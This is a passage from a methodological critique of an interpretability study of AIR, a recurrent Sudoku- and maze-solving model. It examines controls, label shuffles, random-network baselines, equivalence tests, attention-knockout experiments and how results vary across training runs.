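For example, take a query with four clues, eight violated blanks and eight other blanks in its neighbourhood. Suppose the L-update gives each clue 0.01 less attention than the H-update does, and gives every blank the same attention. The change is zero for the violated cells and averages −0.04/12 = −0.0033 over the 12 others. The control is the difference, +0.0033, which lies between the two published values even though violations have no effect on the model's attention. Comparing violated blanks only with other blanks would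 remove this problem, but Shen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Query cells also need to be matched. Violation-adjacent queries tend to come from harder puzzles and earlier cycles than control queries do, which could explain the large gap in layer 3 between control queries (0.244) and violation-adjacent ones (0.037) even if the nearby violations have no effect. Comparing queries from the same puzzle and cycle removes both differences.

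By definition, the classes also differ in whether the query cell itself can be violated. If a query cell's digit clashes with another cell's, that other cell is in its neighbourhood and is also violated, so the query counts as violation-adjacent. Control queries therefore never hold a clashing digit, and the comparison mixes the effect of a nearby clash with the effect of a clash at the query cell itself.

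A matched analysis could work as follows:

1. Take one puzzle in one cycle. List its control queries, and list its violation-adjacent queries whose own digits do not clash.
2. Pair each violation-adjacent query with a control query that has about the same number of clues in its neighbourhood.
3. Subtract the control query's Δ_nbr from its partner's.
4. Average the differences within each puzzle, then compute a confidence interval over puzzles.

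If the large gap between the classes nearly disappears, it came mainly from the state of the board. If it remains, something about the query's surroundings contributes to it. The result would apply only to partly solved boards, because a solved board has no violation-adjacent queries to match.

Matching on too much can also cause bias. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational medical studies, warns against matching on a variable that lies on the path from the cause to the outcome. In AIR, matching queries on their total attention to the neighbourhood would be a mistake, because a nearby violation may affect Δ_nbr by changing that total, and the matching would then hide the effect.

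Other interpretability studies use matched parts of the network as controls. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, and tests whether intervening on a feature tied to a physical concept has a concentrated effect. It compares each such feature with ten control features that have no tie to the concept and are the most similar in average activation and output strength. It applies the same intervention to the controls and subtracts their average result. Without the matching, a feature could stand out just because it was very active.

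*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares selected attention heads in a model that processes images and text with two sets of random heads. The first set comes from the same layers as the selected heads, and the second also attends to the image about as much as they do. The stricter matching removed none of the effects on how much the model depended on the selected heads, so the amount of attention to the image did not explain those effects.

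### Shuffling the violated labels

Label shuffling shows how large the control statistic can become when the labels carry no information. The attention maps stay exactly as they were, and only the labels move:

1. Compute the statistic with the real violated labels.
2. Reassign the labels to randomly chosen cells and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat R times, and count the number b of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.
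4. Report p = (b + 1) / (R + 1).

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possibilities, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 shuffles and about 0.001 with 1,000.

The shuffle has to change only what the explanation under test depends on. A query with 4 violated cells among its 20 neighbours has 4,845 possible placements of the labels, but queries share labels because each violated cell is a neighbour of 20 other cells. Shuffling separately for each query would treat these shared labels as independent, so the shuffled averages would vary too little and the real result would look more exceptional than it is. Each shuffle should rearrange the labels once for the whole board, and every query should use that arrangement.

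Violations also have structure, since every violated cell clashes with at least one other in the same row, column or box, and randomly scattered labels break this pattern. Gene networks pose a comparable problem in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which tests whether attention in biological models reveals how genes regulate one another. The paper uses 1,000 plain label shuffles, plus 200 permutations that keep each gene's number of links.

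The Sudoku counterpart is to rearrange the violated labels and leave the attention in place. Swapping rows within a band of three, swapping whole bands, doing the same for columns, and reflecting the board along its diagonal all preserve which cells share a row, column or box. Together they give (3!)⁸ × 2 = 3,359,232 rearrangements. Labels that shared a row, column or box before a rearrangement still share one afterwards. A label can move from a blank to a clue, so the comparison restricted to blanks is still necessary.

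Shuffling the labels doesn't fix a badly chosen statistic. In the example where L multiplies every weight by 1.5, random labels would give a within-neighbourhood control of zero on average, while the real labels give +0.00625. The shuffle would correctly detect a link between the labels and the change in attention, but that link exists only because H already favours violated cells. Using the difference in shares as the statistic avoids this problem.

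### Networks that have not learned the task

All of these controls use the trained model, so they can't show whether training produced the pattern. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which covers models of brain recordings, uses each control to test one rival explanation, including that the architecture alone is responsible. Under this protocol, passing a later control doesn't make up for failing an earlier one. The same rule makes sense for AIR. If an untrained copy had the same locality gap, careful matching of queries could not support the claim that AIR learned it.

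*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that interpretability has similar problems, and proposes repeating each analysis on randomised networks. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with random networks in place of shuffles.

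One test in the paper used simple classifiers to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative from BERT's internal activity. The classifiers did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words they receive, so the comparison with guessing gave the trained network credit for information already in its input.

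The same test can also confirm a finding. The paper predicts the coordinates of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word representations entering the first layer already explain about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Randomised layers reduce this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers increase it slightly. The clear gap in the final layers shows that the trained model learned something about geography beyond what its input contained.

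In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that some image explanations still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised. Other studies from 2018 and 2019 recovered linguistic information from random representations. Control tasks instead keep the trained network and give each word a random but fixed label. A classifier that predicts these labels well must be memorising words, so its success on a real task is weak evidence about the network.

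The random-network test would take little compute for AIR because the copies need no training. The architecture gives some reason to expect a gap even without training. Only the L-update receives the puzzle, and AIR's position encoding makes attention scores depend on how far apart two cells are in the sequence. Cells in the same row are close together in that sequence, so an untrained head might treat them differently from other cells.

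The violation contrast needs more care because an untrained model's decoded board would be nonsense. If the board had the same digit everywhere, every cell would be violated, and the within-neighbourhood control would be undefined because no neighbour would be free of a clash. Using the trained model's violation labels for the same puzzle and cycle would solve this.

Random networks might also be too weak a control. If their attention is spread almost evenly, both updates will put about a quarter of it in the neighbourhood, and Δ_nbr will be close to zero even if the same architecture would produce a difference with sharper attention. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several alternatives, including partly trained models and networks with only some of their blocks randomised. Another option is to shuffle the entries within each trained weight matrix, which keeps the size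 of the weights but destroys what they encode. Shen and colleagues do not report attention for any random network.

### AIR with the puzzle in both updates

Shen and colleagues did train a version of AIR that would make an excellent control for locality. In this symmetric model, both updates receive the puzzle:

L-update: z_L ← f(z_L + z_H + x; θ)

H-update: z_H ← f(z_H + z_L + x; θ)

The symmetric model has the same order of updates, number of weights and training procedure as AIR, and it still decodes its answer from z_H. The locality gap should largely disappear in this model if the L-update is local because it alone receives the puzzle, but should remain if the gap comes from the L-update's position in the cycle.

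The symmetric model solves 52.1% of Sudokus, compared with 60.0% for the default. In their web summary, Shen and colleagues show that its two states no longer look distinct when decoded. They also compare what happens in each model when one state is frozen, but they do not report attention for the symmetric model. The published evidence therefore links the asymmetric input to differences between the states, but this control has not been used to test whether that input is linked to local attention.

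The result would need careful reading because the two update rules apply the same function to the same sum. If the states stop changing between updates, L and H receive identical inputs and produce identical attention maps, so every contrast is exactly zero, again by construction. A gap can appear only in updates made while the states are still changing. This could be a serious limitation on mazes, where the symmetric model's decoded z_L changed at only 1 to 27 positions per puzzle over a whole run, depending on the training run. In AIR, it changed at 932 to 1,840 positions.

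AIR itself is informative in the same situation. If its states have stopped changing, the inputs to the L-update and the H-update differ by exactly x, the encoded puzzle. Drift within the cycle has ended, so any remaining difference in attention must come from x. A gap among settled puzzles would therefore be good evidence that the puzzle input causes the difference, but it would reveal little about how the model finds a solution.

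Shen and colleagues also trained the reverse arrangement, in which only the H-update receives the puzzle. This model solves 58.7% of Sudokus, close to the default. It allows a sharper test than the symmetric version, because Δ_nbr should become negative if receiving the puzzle makes an update local. If Δ_nbr stayed positive, a better explanation would be the order of the updates or the decoding of the answer from z_H.

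### When "near zero" counts as absence

Several of these controls pass only if the effect is absent, and a confidence interval that includes zero is weak evidence of absence. If there are few puzzles, or the results vary a lot between them, the interval can include zero even when the effect is large. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, criticise researchers for treating a non-significant difference as evidence of similarity. They propose that researchers start by assuming there is a problem and then have to provide evidence against it.

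The maze result depends on this distinction. Shen and colleagues conclude that mazes show no separate attention to wrong cells because the control is near zero, but the averages don't determine the control's value. In layer 1, the published figures give a control of exactly zero if about 1.65 of the four adjacent cells are wrong. The same number of wrong cells in layer 3 gives about +0.013, a third of the per-cell locality gap there. The number of wrong cells varies between queries, so the true control could still be close to zero, but only a published interval would show how close.

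An equivalence test makes "close to zero" precise. As Fitzgerald, an economist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes it, the researcher first chooses a region around zero in which an effect would be too small to matter, then tests whether the estimate lies significantly within that region. The edge of the region is called the equivalence margin. For a test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fit inside the region.

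For the maze control in layer 3, a reasonable margin might be a tenth of the locality gap of 0.0412 per cell, or about ±0.004. These invented results show the possible outcomes:

| 90% interval | Includes zero? | Within ±0.004? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 to +0.003 | Yes | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter |
| −0.006 to +0.008 | Yes | No | Undecided |
| +0.001 to +0.003 | No | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
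| +0.005 to +0.009 | No | No | There is an effect large enough to matter |

An ordinary significance test would treat the first two results alike. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the data, because almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. If there is no sensible way to choose a margin, the paper can report the smallest one the result would pass, which is 0.003 for the first row.

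Comparisons between layers need a similar precaution. Suppose the within-neighbourhood control were +0.0025 ± 0.0020 in layer 2 and +0.0015 ± 0.0020 in layer 1. Only the first interval excludes zero, but if the two estimates were independent, their difference would be 0.0010 ± 0.0028. This interval includes zero, so it would not support a claim that attention to violations emerges between the two layers. The better test subtracts one layer's value from the other's for each puzzle and computes an interval for the differences.

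*Negative controls*, a paper on the caveats of the method, points out that opposing biases can cancel and leave a result close to zero. For example, L-updates might favour wrong cells in half the mazes and avoid them in the other half, or they might favour wrong cells while an unrelated difference between cells offsets the effect. Checking the spread between mazes would help to reveal the first case, and comparing matched cells would help with the second.

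A researcher can work out in advance how many mazes an equivalence test needs. If the true effect is zero, the spread between mazes is s and the margin is δ, an 80% chance of passing requires about

K = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s² / δ²

For a margin of 0.004 and a spread of 0.02, the test needs about 214 mazes (K), so the 297 error-adjacent mazes in the study would be enough. With a spread of 0.04, it would need about 860.

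## Changing the attention to see whether it matters

A locality gap can pass every control that leaves the model unchanged and still not help the model solve puzzles, for instance because the same information also reaches the cell by another route. Changing the attention and counting how many puzzles the model still solves tests directly whether the gap matters.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

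Early studies of language models often treated the words with the most attention as the reasons for an answer. As Kadem and Zheng recount, two papers challenged this in 2019. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention distributions could lead to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between attention and other measures of importance. Removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined the result.

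Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year. According to *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), they argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. They also distinguished plausible explanations, which look sensible to people, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg proposed tests for faithfulness. Removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should hurt performance (comprehensiveness), and removing the other parts should not (sufficiency).

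The dispute is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the objection that a model's output doesn't determine its attention. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the earlier evidence came from models that classify text, and runs a direct test on models that generate text. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention, then checks whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without the first step, unchanged behaviour might only mean that the attention had hardly moved.

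### Blocking cells and spreading attention evenly

Shen and colleagues use two interventions on AIR. The first, attention knockout, adds −10⁹ to the scores of chosen cells before the softmax. The exponential of such a score is effectively zero, so those cells get no weight and the softmax divides all the weight among the others. With three keys scoring 2, 1 and 0, blocking the first raises the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. A knockout therefore removes some information and amplifies some.

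Shen and colleagues block a query cell's attention to its neighbourhood, confine its attention to that neighbourhood, or confine it to a random set of the same size. In all three cases the query cell can still attend to itself and to the prefix tokens.

The second intervention, diffuse attention, gives every position the same weight. Every cell then receives the same average over the whole sequence, so attention can no longer send one cell's digit specifically to the cells that depend on it.

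Neither intervention changes the model's weights. Shen and colleagues test five training runs on the same 1,000 puzzles per task and alter every head and layer of the chosen update type. They alter all the L-updates but leave the final H-update of each cycle unchanged, because it produces the state they decode the answer from.

The effects of L and H interventions are hard to compare because an L intervention changes four updates per cycle and an H intervention changes only one. Over 16 cycles, the totals are 64 and 16. L interventions would therefore probably do more harm even if L and H attention were equally important, although the intact H-update at the end of each cycle may repair some of the damage. Altering a single L-update per cycle would give a fairer comparison.

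The table gives averages over the five runs.

| Altered attention | Sudoku: cells correct | Sudoku: solved | Maze: cells correct | Maze: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 55.2% | 99.0% | 71.0% |
| L spread evenly | 51.2% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.1% |
| L without its neighbourhood | 53.7% | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.0% |
| L confined to its neighbourhood | 64.2% | 12.8% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| L confined to random cells | 51.1% | 0.0% | 84.6% | 0.0% |
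| H spread evenly | 78.5% | 36.9% | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| H without its neighbourhood | 59.8% | 0.8% | 98.9% | 68.5% |
| H confined to its neighbourhood | 81.7% | 51.2% | 98.6% | 55.4% |
| L confined, H spread evenly | 60.4% | 4.4% | 92.0% | 0.1% |
| L spread evenly, H confined | 57.2% | 0.1% | 87.8% | 0.0% |
| Both spread evenly | 47.3% | 0.0% | 84.3% | 0.0% |

### Sudoku: both updates need the neighbourhood

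Without targeted attention in its L-updates, AIR solves essentially no Sudokus. Blocking the neighbourhood has the same effect as spreading attention evenly, so the neighbourhood passes the comprehensiveness test. It fails the sufficiency test, because confining L to the neighbourhood cuts the share of puzzles solved from 55.2% to 12.8%. On control queries in layer 3, L places only about a quarter of its attention outside the neighbourhood, which would look minor on a heatmap. Serrano and Smith's warning about low-attention words seems to apply to Sudoku cells too.

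The H-update results don't fit the idea of a global update very well. AIR still solves 51.2% of the puzzles when H can attend only to the neighbourhood, so on Sudoku most of what H collects from further away isn't needed. AIR solves only 0.8% when H can't attend to the neighbourhood, so H-updates depend on it too, although they are less local than L-updates.

The 0.8% is also evidence of a problem with knockouts. Spreading H's attention evenly leaves a cell with hardly any way to tell which digits its neighbours hold, yet AIR still solves 36.9% of the puzzles, so losing that information in one H-update per cycle can't easily explain a fall to 0.8%. Much of the extra damage probably comes from amplifying everything outside the neighbourhood, which in layer 3 normally gets about half of H's attention on control queries and gets all of it after the knockout. This matters less for L-updates,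 because both interventions reduce solving to zero.

Shen and colleagues also divide the number of rule violations in the final board by the number of wrong cells. The ratio is 0.84 for the unaltered model, 1.41 when L's attention is spread evenly and 0.91 when H's attention is spread evenly. They take this as support for the idea that L helps keep the board consistent with the rules.

The larger number of mistakes is unlikely to explain the rise. One random wrong digit on an otherwise correct board puts three or four cells in violation, and the number of violating cells per wrong digit falls as mistakes increase, because their clashes overlap. The comparison with H is weaker, because spreading H's attention leaves only 21.5% of cells wrong, compared with 48.8% for L. Knocking out the neighbourhood in H leaves 40.2% wrong and would be a better match, but Shen and colleagues don't report violations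 for it.

### True neighbours against random cells

For reasons unrelated to Sudoku, confining L to 20 cells might do less damage than blocking 20 cells. The matched-size control tests this by allowing 20 random cells instead of the 20 neighbours. AIR gets 64.2% of cells right with the neighbours and 51.1% with random cells.

Random cells are therefore no better than evenly spread attention, which gives 51.2%. The true neighbours recover 13.0 of the 32.4 points lost by spreading attention evenly, or about 40%. The evidence favours the true neighbours over random cells but is not conclusive. The difference between them has a p-value of 0.053 when each training run counts as one observation. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and measures of spread, runs from about 0 to 26 points.

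The random sets may also make the difference look too small. If each set is drawn from all 80 other cells, it contains five true neighbours on average (20 × 20/80), so the control leaves about a quarter of the neighbourhood accessible. Drawing only from the 60 cells outside the neighbourhood would give a cleaner contrast.

For mazes, the neighbourhood in this test is the 5×5 window, which has up to 24 cells. A random set of 24 from the other 899 cells contains fewer than one true neighbour on average. AIR gets 93.8% of cells right with the true window and 84.6% with random cells (p < 0.0001).

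On mazes, L evidently needs information from nearby cells in particular, because random links give worse answers than the window even though they spread information faster. With the window, information can move only two cells per layer, or eight per L-update, so it needs four L-updates to cross the 30×30 grid. With random links, it could reach most of the grid in about three layers.

Nearby cells are still not enough to solve most mazes. With L confined to the window, AIR solves 1.6% of mazes. A maze counts as solved only if all 900 cells are right, and at 93.8% accuracy about 56 are wrong on average.

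### Does H need its wider view on mazes?

Confining H's attention to the 5×5 window reduces the share of mazes solved from 71.0% to 55.4% but barely changes the share of correct cells. Shen and colleagues conclude that H's attention beyond this window helps solve whole mazes.

The evidence for this is weaker than for L. The reported p-value of 0.033 matches the published averages and spreads only if the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Spreading H's attention evenly lowers performance by only 3.7 points, although it prevents H from singling out any distant cell. H might need only a rough summary of the whole maze, which an even average could supply. Alternatively, the confined H-updates may perform worse because the knockout increases the weights of nearby cells.

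Shen and colleagues also find that keeping L local and H diffuse gives 92.0% correct maze cells, while the reverse gives 87.8% (p = 0.026). They read this as support for a division of labour in which each update has its own attention pattern.

But the same difference would appear if only L's attention mattered. With H unaltered, a local L gives 93.8% and a diffuse L gives 87.9%, a gap of 5.9 points, larger than the 4.2 points between the combinations. When L is diffuse, a local H does better than a diffuse one, by 3.5 points on mazes and 9.9 on Sudoku. The study has no condition in which both are local, so it cannot show that H benefits from a wider view when L is local.

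### Altered attention is unfamiliar to the model

AIR's training never included blocked cells or perfectly even attention. A failure could therefore mean that the model needed the missing information, or that the intervention produced internal states the model had never learned to handle. Recurrence makes the second problem more severe, because the model feeds each distorted state into the next update.

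Setting a head's output to zero can create unusual activations. Kadem and Zheng describe a standard way to reduce this problem by replacing the output with the head's average over a dataset. An equivalent test for AIR would replace each attention map with that head's average map over many puzzles. Attention in L-updates would still favour the neighbourhood but would no longer vary with the current board. If AIR still solved the puzzles, a fixed local pattern would be enough. If it failed on most of them, its attention would need to depend on the digits in neighbouring cells.

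A gentler intervention would mix the learned weights with even ones:

new weight = (1 − a) × learned weight + a × even weight

Here a = 0 leaves the model alone and a = 1 is the diffuse intervention. For control queries in layer 3, lowering L's neighbourhood mass of 0.76 to H's 0.52, with 0.25 as the even level, requires

a = (0.76 − 0.52) / (0.76 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47

At that strength, the intervention would remove only the measured gap between L and H. The published interventions go much further. They show that L-updates need targeted access to their neighbourhood, but not that L has to be more local than H. Plotting the solve rate against a would also show whether performance declines steadily or collapses at the first unfamiliar input.

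### All layers at once

The interventions act on all four layers at once, so they can't confirm claims about particular layers, such as the claim that L-updates put extra attention on violated cells in layers 2 and 3. Blocking the whole neighbourhood in every layer prevents attention to violated and unviolated cells alike, and it also stops layers 0 and 1 from collecting the information that later layers use. The solve rate would therefore fall to zero even if the extra attention to violated cells were useless.

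A direct test would block only the violated neighbours in layers 2 and 3 of the L-updates. As a control, it would block an equal number of unviolated neighbours in the same layers. A larger loss from blocking the violated ones would suggest that the model uses them in particular. Repeating both versions in layers 0 and 1 would show whether the effect is specific to the deeper layers. Until someone runs a test like this, the violation result describes where AIR attends, without causal evidence that this attention matters.

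### One random draw

Shen and colleagues sampled the random cells once, with a fixed seed, and used the same sets for all five training runs. The spread between runs therefore doesn't include the variation that would come from sampling different cells, and the p-values don't account for it.

How much this matters depends on the experiment, as Xu (2026) found in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu removed attention heads that seemed responsible for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence (for example, predicting B after A because "A B" appeared earlier in the text). As a control, Xu removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, originally with one random draw and later with eight more seeds. The table gives accuracy on the induction task.

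| Language model | Nothing removed | First random draw | Average of 8 more draws | Range of the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |

For OLMo 1B, the first draw was typical, and one would have been enough. For Pythia 1B, the first draw was higher than all eight others. In that draw, removing random heads made the model nine times as accurate as the baseline, while the other draws averaged about twice the baseline. Xu could not find a mechanism behind the jump. The paper accepts a single draw if the random control has a small effect in a consistent direction, and recommends at least five if the effect is large or has an unexpected sign.

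By that rule AIR needs more draws, since confining L to random cells lowers cell accuracy on Sudoku by 32.5 points. The choice of draw may matter less than in Pythia, though. Xu's draws pick a handful of heads, so one unusual head can dominate the result. A draw for AIR picks a separate set for each of the 81 cells, or 1,620 links in total. If each set is drawn from all the other cells, about 405 of these links lead to true neighbours, and 95% of draws would have between roughly 375 and 435. Draws would therefore differ little in how many true neighbours they include. The maze result would probably hold with a new draw, but the Sudoku p-value is so close to 0.05 that a new draw could move it to either side.

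Random sets also differ in structure from Sudoku neighbours, and redrawing them wouldn't fix this. Sudoku neighbours are mutual, and all nine cells of a row are neighbours of one another, but random sets have neither property. Scrambling the positions of the 81 cells and using the rows, columns and boxes of the scrambled board would preserve both. Each cell would still have 20 mutual neighbours in overlapping groups, but most would not be its real neighbours.

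### A study in which the high-level state looks more local

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, seem to find the opposite of the AIR result. They studied released versions of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, AIR's two predecessors, using activation patching. They add random noise to one cell's vector in one of the stored states, let the model continue, and measure how much the state changes at every cell compared with a clean run. Locality is the share of the change that falls near the source:

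locality = total change in the source's neighbourhood / total change over all cells

In all six combinations of model and task, noise in z_H stayed at least as local within z_H as noise in z_L did within z_L. The difference was clearest for the Tiny Recursive Model on mazes, where the values were 0.580 for z_H and 0.032 for z_L, against a chance level of 0.026. On Sudoku, where the chance level was 0.111, the values for z_H and z_L were 0.193 and 0.154 in the Tiny Recursive Model, and 0.374 and 0.371 in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

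An attention map shows where a cell reads from in one step, while patching shows where a disturbance ends up after the whole update, including the part that stays in place in the residual stream. An update could therefore read from all over the board and still leave a disturbance mostly where it started.

The two papers also define the neighbourhood differently, which makes this difference larger. For Sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura use the 3×3 box and count the source cell itself, since their chance level of 0.111 is 9/81. Shen and colleagues leave out the query cell and include its row and column. When Miyanishi and Morimura remove the source cell in a separate Sudoku analysis, the remaining change is spread over boxes, rows and columns at close to chance level.

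A rough calculation shows how much the source cell could explain. Suppose a share s of the change stays in the source and the rest spreads at random, with 10% of it landing in the same box. Then

locality = s + 0.10 × (1 − s)

For the Tiny Recursive Model, s would be about 0.10 for H and 0.06 for L. The whole Sudoku difference could arise because z_H retains its own contents slightly better, so the difference doesn't show whether H-updates read from neighbours.

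Even within the same study, whether L or H ranks higher depends on the measure. Miyanishi and Morimura also calculate how strongly a tiny change at each cell affects the others, and what share of the influence on a cell comes from that cell itself. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, this share is higher for L than for H on both mazes (0.331 against 0.225) and Sudoku (0.289 against 0.205). In the Tiny Recursive Model, it is higher for H on mazes (0.701 against 0.576) and nearly equal on Sudoku.

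The difference in measures is enough to reconcile the two studies on Sudoku, but the maze results are harder to reconcile. The gap between 0.580 and 0.032 is very large, and separate networks can't explain it, because the Tiny Recursive Model shares one network between its updates, as AIR does. The source cell may account for much of this gap too, but Miyanishi and Morimura report the analysis without it only for Sudoku. The models also differ in their training and in the number of updates per cycle. In addition, the patching covers one chosen point in the run and 30 to 50 examples per task, while the attention averages cover eight cycles and up to 1,000 puzzles.

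Applying both measures to both models would separate these explanations. Patching AIR without counting the source cell would show whether its L-updates pass information mainly between neighbours, as their attention suggests. Measuring Δ_nbr in the Tiny Recursive Model would show whether its L-updates attend locally. If its H-updates were more local than its L-updates, the AIR finding would not extend even to the model AIR most resembles.

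## Repeating the analysis on other training runs and with other choices

The AIR finding has to hold in copies of AIR trained from different random starting points before it can extend to other designs. A puzzle-level confidence interval doesn't measure how much results vary between those copies. The published Δ_nbr for control queries in layer 3 is 0.244 ± 0.002, and that interval applies only to the same trained model on more Sudokus of the same kind. A retrained model could have a Δ_nbr of 0.15 or 0.35 without contradicting it.

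It therefore matters how many runs the attention tables draw on. Shen and colleagues don't state this, though they report using five runs for the accuracy tables and the interventions, and three for an experiment in which they freeze one of the states. For the attention tables they give only the number of puzzles, which suggests a single run. If they had pooled several runs, a puzzle would probably count as a control puzzle if any run solved it, so the number of control puzzles should be well above the 550 or so that one run solves, but it is 489. This doesn't settle the question, but it is safest to read the tables as describing one Sudoku model and one maze model. The evidence from the decoded boards covers more runs, since Shen and colleagues inspected all five per task and found a complete z_H and a partly undecided z_L in every one.

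### One frozen state, three different models

In the freeze experiment, Shen and colleagues hold one state fixed while the other keeps updating. After each update, they decode the free state and count the cells whose values have changed since the previous update. They add up these counts over all cycles and compare the total with that of an unfrozen model. The table shows the difference for three training runs of AIR, each averaged over 1,000 puzzles. The means and intervals are calculated from the three published values.

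| Task | Frozen | Counted | Run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean | 95% interval over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | z_L | z_H | −7.3 | −80.1 | +2,091.2 | +668 | −2,400 to +3,730 |
| Sudoku | z_H | z_L | −1,219.2 | −1,025.7 | −811.1 | −1,019 | −1,530 to −510 |
| Maze | z_L | z_H | +2,700.6 | +80.5 | +1,803.3 | +1,528 | −1,780 to +4,840 |
| Maze | z_H | z_L | +1,188.5 | +9,478.4 | +1,126.9 | +3,931 | −8,000 to +15,870 |

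From the first row, a researcher with only run 1 would have concluded that freezing z_L reduces activity in z_H, while one with only run 2 would have reported a ninefold increase. In either case the interval over puzzles would have been reassuringly narrow. If the differences varied between puzzles with a standard deviation of 200, for example, the mean difference in run 2 would be 2,091 ± 12. The three models' unfrozen totals for z_H are nearly the same (250, 242 and 258), so a researcher would find no warning in their ordinary behaviour.

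With each run as one observation, the calculation for the first row is

mean = (−7.3 − 80.1 + 2,091.2) / 3 = 668

standard deviation = 1,233

interval = 668 ± 4.30 × 1,233 / √3 = 668 ± 3,063

where 4.30 is the t multiplier for three observations. These three values don't look like draws from the bell curve it assumes. No run is anywhere near the mean, so the list of three values is more informative than the interval. Shen and colleagues publish that list and point out that a single run drives the increase.

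The second row shows that three runs can be enough when their results are close. In the last row, all three results are in the same direction, but run 1's result is about eight times as large as the others, so the interval includes zero. A shared direction is also weak evidence with so few runs, because three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, and five do so one time in sixteen.

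The raw totals suggest why more puzzles would not have helped. With z_L frozen, the decoded z_H changes 243.0, 162.0 and 2,349.0 times on average in the three Sudoku runs, which is 3, 2 and 29 times the 81 cells on the board. The maze totals are 4, 1 and 3 times 900. In AIR the puzzle reaches z_H only through z_L, and both states start with the same fixed vector in every cell. If z_L stays frozen at that starting value, z_H never receives the puzzle and every cell is computed identically. All the cells on the Sudoku board then show the same digit and switch to another together, 29 times in run 2 and two or three times in the others.

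This is an inference from the totals, but the symmetric model supports it. In that model, H-updates receive the puzzle directly, and none of the corresponding totals is a multiple of the board size. If the inference is right, the frozen model did the same thing on all 1,000 puzzles, so each run gave only one observation of its behavior. The first row would then show how H-updates behave without a puzzle, which is a narrower result than showing how z_H depends on a changing z_L.

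### Why more puzzles cannot replace more runs

Suppose researchers test R training runs on the same K puzzles. We can split each result into an overall mean, an offset for the run, an offset for the puzzle, and a remainder specific to that run and puzzle. If the offsets and remainders are independent, the variance of the average is

variance = V_run / R + V_puzzle / K + V_rest / (R × K)

A run's offset is the same for all its puzzles, so averaging over puzzles does not reduce it. As K grows, the second and third terms approach zero and the variance approaches V_run / R.

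In the first row of the freeze table, V_run is about 1,233², so the first term is about 507,000. If the other two parts each had a standard deviation of 200, their terms would be 40 and 13. The standard error is therefore 712 with 1,000 puzzles, and it would still be 712 with all 422,786 held-out Sudokus. Using twelve runs instead of three would halve it.

The ±0.002 in the attention table does not include V_run, which we cannot estimate from one run. If Δ_nbr in layer 3 varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, an interval that included this variation would be about ±0.06. That is thirty times the published width, but 0.244 would still be clearly positive. In layer 1, where the mean for violation-adjacent queries is 0.002, a standard deviation of only 0.002 would reverse the sign in about one run out of six. The claim that L-updates are more local in every layer is therefore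 much more likely to fail in a new run than the claim about layer 3.

Adding runs also reduces the multiplier. A 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Going from three to five roughly halves the interval with only two more runs, and Shen and colleagues had already trained five.

Sellam and colleagues introduced a resampling method for this situation, the Multi-Bootstrap, along with a collection of retrained BERT models called the MultiBERTs. It extends the cluster bootstrap by resampling the training runs as well as the puzzles:

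1. Draw R runs at random from the R available, with replacement.
2. Draw K puzzles in the same way, and use this set for every run drawn.
3. Average the contrast over all combinations of these runs and puzzles.
4. Repeat, and take the middle 95% of the averages, as in the cluster bootstrap.

Using one set of puzzles for all the runs in a draw preserves the tendency of hard puzzles to be hard for every model.

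However, the method can't make up for a shortage of runs. With one run, step 1 always picks the same model, so the result is the puzzle-level interval again. With the three runs in the first row of the freeze table, about 30% of draws leave out run 2 and give a small negative average. One draw in 27 consists of run 2 three times, and one in 27 consists of run 1 three times. The middle 95% of averages therefore stretches from about −80 to +2,091, which is the range of the data. The interval from the formula is three times as wide, which is more realistic for three observations.

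### What counts as the same finding

A head's number has no meaning outside its own model, so the gap found in head 1 of layer 0 could appear in a different head of that layer in a second AIR model. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the layer adds up their contributions, so swapping two heads, along with their parts of the output matrix, does not change the network's behaviour. Two runs could therefore learn the same eight heads in a different order.

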